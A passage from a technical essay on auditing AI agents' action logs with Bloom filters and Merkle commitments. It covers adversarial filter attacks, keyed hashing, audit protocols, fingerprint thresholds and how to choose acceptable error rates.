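In filters that allow deletions, such as counting Bloom filters, deleting an item that was never inserted can clear bits belonging to other items. The filter may then wrongly report those items as "certainly absent", a problem Filić and Kocher's paper also covers. An operator who uses a counting Bloom filter to show how often an agent sent the same email should therefore only add to it.

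### Keys against outsiders

The main defence against outsiders is a secret key in the hash functions, so that nobody without the key can work out which bits an item will set. Naor and Yogev proved that some cryptography is unavoidable, because a filter smaller than an exact list can withstand attackers with realistic computing power only if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). Their solution encrypts each item with a secret key before inserting it. This adds only the key, perhaps 16 bytes, to the filter's size, and the encryption instructions in modern processors make the filter about as fast as an unprotected one.

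*Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures* (Filić, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2022) finds that protecting a Bloom filter with a key takes roughly twice the storage, which would mean 24 MB instead of 12 MB for the fleet. This is more than Naor and Yogev's figure, partly because the attacker it considers can see the whole array and keep adding items, whereas Naor and Yogev's can only look things up. The paper leaves open whether its bound is tight, so the storage needed may be lower. *Probabilistic Data Structures in Adversarial Environments* (Clayton, Patton and Shrimpton, 2019) reports that salts or secret keys give provable security with little overhead.

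A secret key does not make a Bloom filter secure under every definition. In *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, Tirmazi (2025) proves that a standard Bloom filter with a secret key fails one test in all practical cases. In this test, the attacker chooses an item and either bets that it is a false positive or passes. A correct bet gains 1/ε and a wrong one loses 1/(1 − ε), where ε is the filter's expected error rate, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. An attacker could profit, for example, by betting only when the filter happens to contain more 1s than usual. This seems unlikely to matter for a large log, because in a filter for 10 million items the number of 1s varies so little that the error rate would typically stay within a thousandth of its expected value.

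Software mistakes are probably a greater danger. Filić, Hofmann and colleagues studied the filters and similar structures in Redis, a popular database, and found that its low-level design choices allowed more powerful attacks than the known general ones.

Kumar also suggests choosing the number of hash functions for the worst case. With four instead of seven, the fleet's 12 MB filter would have an error rate of 1.4% on an ordinary day, but an attacker who chose every entry could raise it only to 3%. This defence works even if the key leaks.

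### Limits on the operator

None of this restrains the operator, who builds the filter and has to know the key. Filić and Unnikrishnan's analysis assumes that whoever keeps the filter is honest. It leaves open how a user could get guarantees about the filter's accuracy, and an auditor is in the same position.

An operator who skipped required checks could fill the array with 1s so that every lookup succeeds. Dallachiesa and colleagues' verifier detects this by looking up random values, but an auditor who holds the array can count the 1s instead. If a share *s* of the bits are 1 and there are *k* hash functions, the error rate is *s*^*k*. With seven hash functions and a cap of 52% on the share of 1s, the error rate cannot exceed about 1.03%.

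The cap doesn't stop an operator from making one particular check appear, because that takes at most seven extra bits out of 96 million. The order of the steps matters more:

1. The operator publishes the Merkle root of the day's log.
2. The auditor sends a random key, or both sides take one from a public beacon.
3. The operator builds the filter with that key and sends it.
4. The auditor counts the 1s, opens some random records and looks each of them up in the filter.

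The key arrives after the root, so nobody can choose log entries that collide under it. The operator also can't search for a key that makes a missing check look present, because it doesn't choose the key. If the operator had left 0.1% of the log out of the filter, checking 3,200 records in the last step would detect this with 96% probability. But the operator has to build the filter after the auditor or the beacon supplies the key, which is awkward for a vehicle with an unreliable signal.

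### Collisions, filter errors and thresholds

Auditors also rely on hashes and model fingerprints, whose errors behave differently from a filter's:

| Error | Typical rate | What sets the rate | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two records in a day's log share a SHA-256 hash | Less than 1 in 10^63 | The length of the hash | A break in the hash function |
| A filter matches an item that is not in it | 1% to one in a million | The designer, by choosing a size | Too many items, or chosen ones |
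| An honest model run exceeds a fingerprint's threshold | 1% | Honest runs measured in advance | New GPUs or software |

An auditor can ignore accidental collisions between full-length hashes. Two parties comparing their logs can save space by shortening the hashes to 8-byte digests, which have about a 3 in a million chance of an accidental collision among 10 million items. But without a secret key, someone could find two emails with the same digest in roughly 4 billion attempts, which takes a graphics card seconds. Kumar lists shortened hashes among the main reasons that attacks on filters work.

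Error rates are harder to predict for fingerprint thresholds because no formula exists for calculating them. Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds from honest runs, but for one model they had to decide which runs counted as honest. One inference program differed from the others about as much as a deliberate reduction in precision did, so they left it out of their main comparison. An auditor who made the same choice could accuse a provider who had merely installed that program.

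Errors in fingerprint checks also tend to occur together. A filter's false matches are nearly independent, so 3,200 lookups at a 1% error rate give about 32 false matches nearly every time. Fingerprint checks at the same rate would also flag about 32 of 3,200 honest runs on average, but a new type of GPU could push most of the runs over the threshold at once. Checking more runs on that hardware would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

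Untidy records can also cause false alarms. For example, if an honest harness stores shortened copies of long files, a comparison with a second writer's record may flag the missing text as an omission.

### The filter screens and the record decides

An auditor can accept many false matches if each match leads only to a request for the record, which the operator can open with an inclusion proof in less than 3 KB.

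When the match is false, there is no such record to open, so a dishonest operator can claim that a real match is false too. To test the claim, the operator opens other records that together set all the bits the auditor found. For a false match in the 1% filter, seven records are always enough. If the agent did send the email, other records would set all seven of its bits only 1% of the time, so the claim would fail 99% of the time. This test works only if the operator committed to the log before learning the key. Otherwise, it could have added harmless entries to set the bits.

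Each explanation uses bandwidth and shows the auditor records that have nothing to do with the search. For a million lookups, the totals would be:

| Filter's error rate | Filter | False matches to explain | Unrelated records opened | Total data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 MB | 10,000 | Up to 70,000 | 207 MB |
| One in 10,000 | 24 MB | 100 | Up to 1,300 | 28 MB |
| One in a million | 36 MB | 1 | 20 | 36 MB |

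The smallest filter causes the most traffic and protects privacy the least. An error rate of one in 10,000 needs the least data, but the more accurate filter is probably worth another 8 MB because it exposes very few unrelated people.

There is also a theoretical reason to split the work this way. *Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* notes that an attacker can drive a filter's error rate towards 100% by repeating lookups known to give wrong answers. It proves that no small filter can correct itself well enough to prevent this, even if it is told of each mistake immediately. A filter that combines a small local part with a larger remote part can prevent it. In an audit, the auditor holds the filter and the operator holds the log, so the auditor could keep a list of the matches the operator has disproved.

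For required checks, the auditor should also open a random sample of the matches, because an operator may have inserted checks that never ran.

An opened record settles a match only if it contains enough detail. Nian and colleagues measure this separately from coverage, with one score for how many relevant actions appear in the log and another for whether the surviving fields are enough to reconstruct them. Legal questions require even more detail. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a log that shows only what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. Such a log can show that an agent sent something, but not whether protected data left the organisation, because that depends on the type of data and where it went. It also can't show whether a person could have intervened, which depends on who had the authority and how much time they had.

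### Whether a match can support an accusation

Some people would go further and say that a lossy digest should never support an accusation. Zhao's rule for a sound audit supports them, because it requires a verdict of "undecidable" when the same evidence fits both innocence and guilt. However low the error rate is, a match fits both a log that contains the email and one that doesn't. In practice, "possibly present" can also easily become "present" in a manager's summary, and the accused person has no record to dispute.

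Taken literally, Zhao's standard would rule out inclusion proofs too, because a hash collision is possible in principle. Auditors already accept some chance of error, so the dispute is about how small that chance has to be. If built honestly, a 72 MB filter for the fleet would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of error, which is much lower than the chance that the person reading it makes a mistake.

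Even so, the objection seems right for forbidden actions. The record is only 3 KB, so an auditor has little reason to accuse anyone without first requesting it. If the operator has deleted the record before the agreed date, the auditor can hold the operator responsible for that breach, which is much easier to prove than the email.

For required checks, a "certainly absent" result can fairly start a case against an operator, because that result is exact even though the filter is lossy. The operator should then get a chance to open the missing record, in case the two sides spelled it differently.

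### Finding an acceptable rate

The right error rate depends mostly on how common violations are and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a false accusation is 99 times as harmful as a missed violation. An auditor should then accuse someone only if the chance of guilt is above 99%. If one in 10,000 queried actions is a real violation, a filter without a second stage needs an error rate of about one in a million to reach that level. With a second stage, a false match leads only to an inquiry, so a higher rate may be acceptable.

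An auditor could estimate how common violations are by opening random records. If the auditor opened 30,000 and found no violations, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. Opening that many records over the slow link would take just under two hours.

An auditor can also easily measure the filter's own error rate. If they look up 3 million invented items without a single match, which takes a laptop seconds, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Fingerprints take more work to test. By the same reasoning, showing that fewer than 1% of honest runs fail takes about 300 honest runs without a failure, and the auditor has to repeat them for every new combination of hardware and software. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million runs each time.

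The most useful evidence would probably come from a drill. Agents would send a few hundred test emails, and auditors would check for those emails and a few hundred that were never sent, without knowing which were which. The measured error rate would cover every kind of mistake, including misspelled names, lost records and misread results. If misspelled names caused 5% of the sent emails to come back as "certainly absent", a larger filter would not fix those errors.
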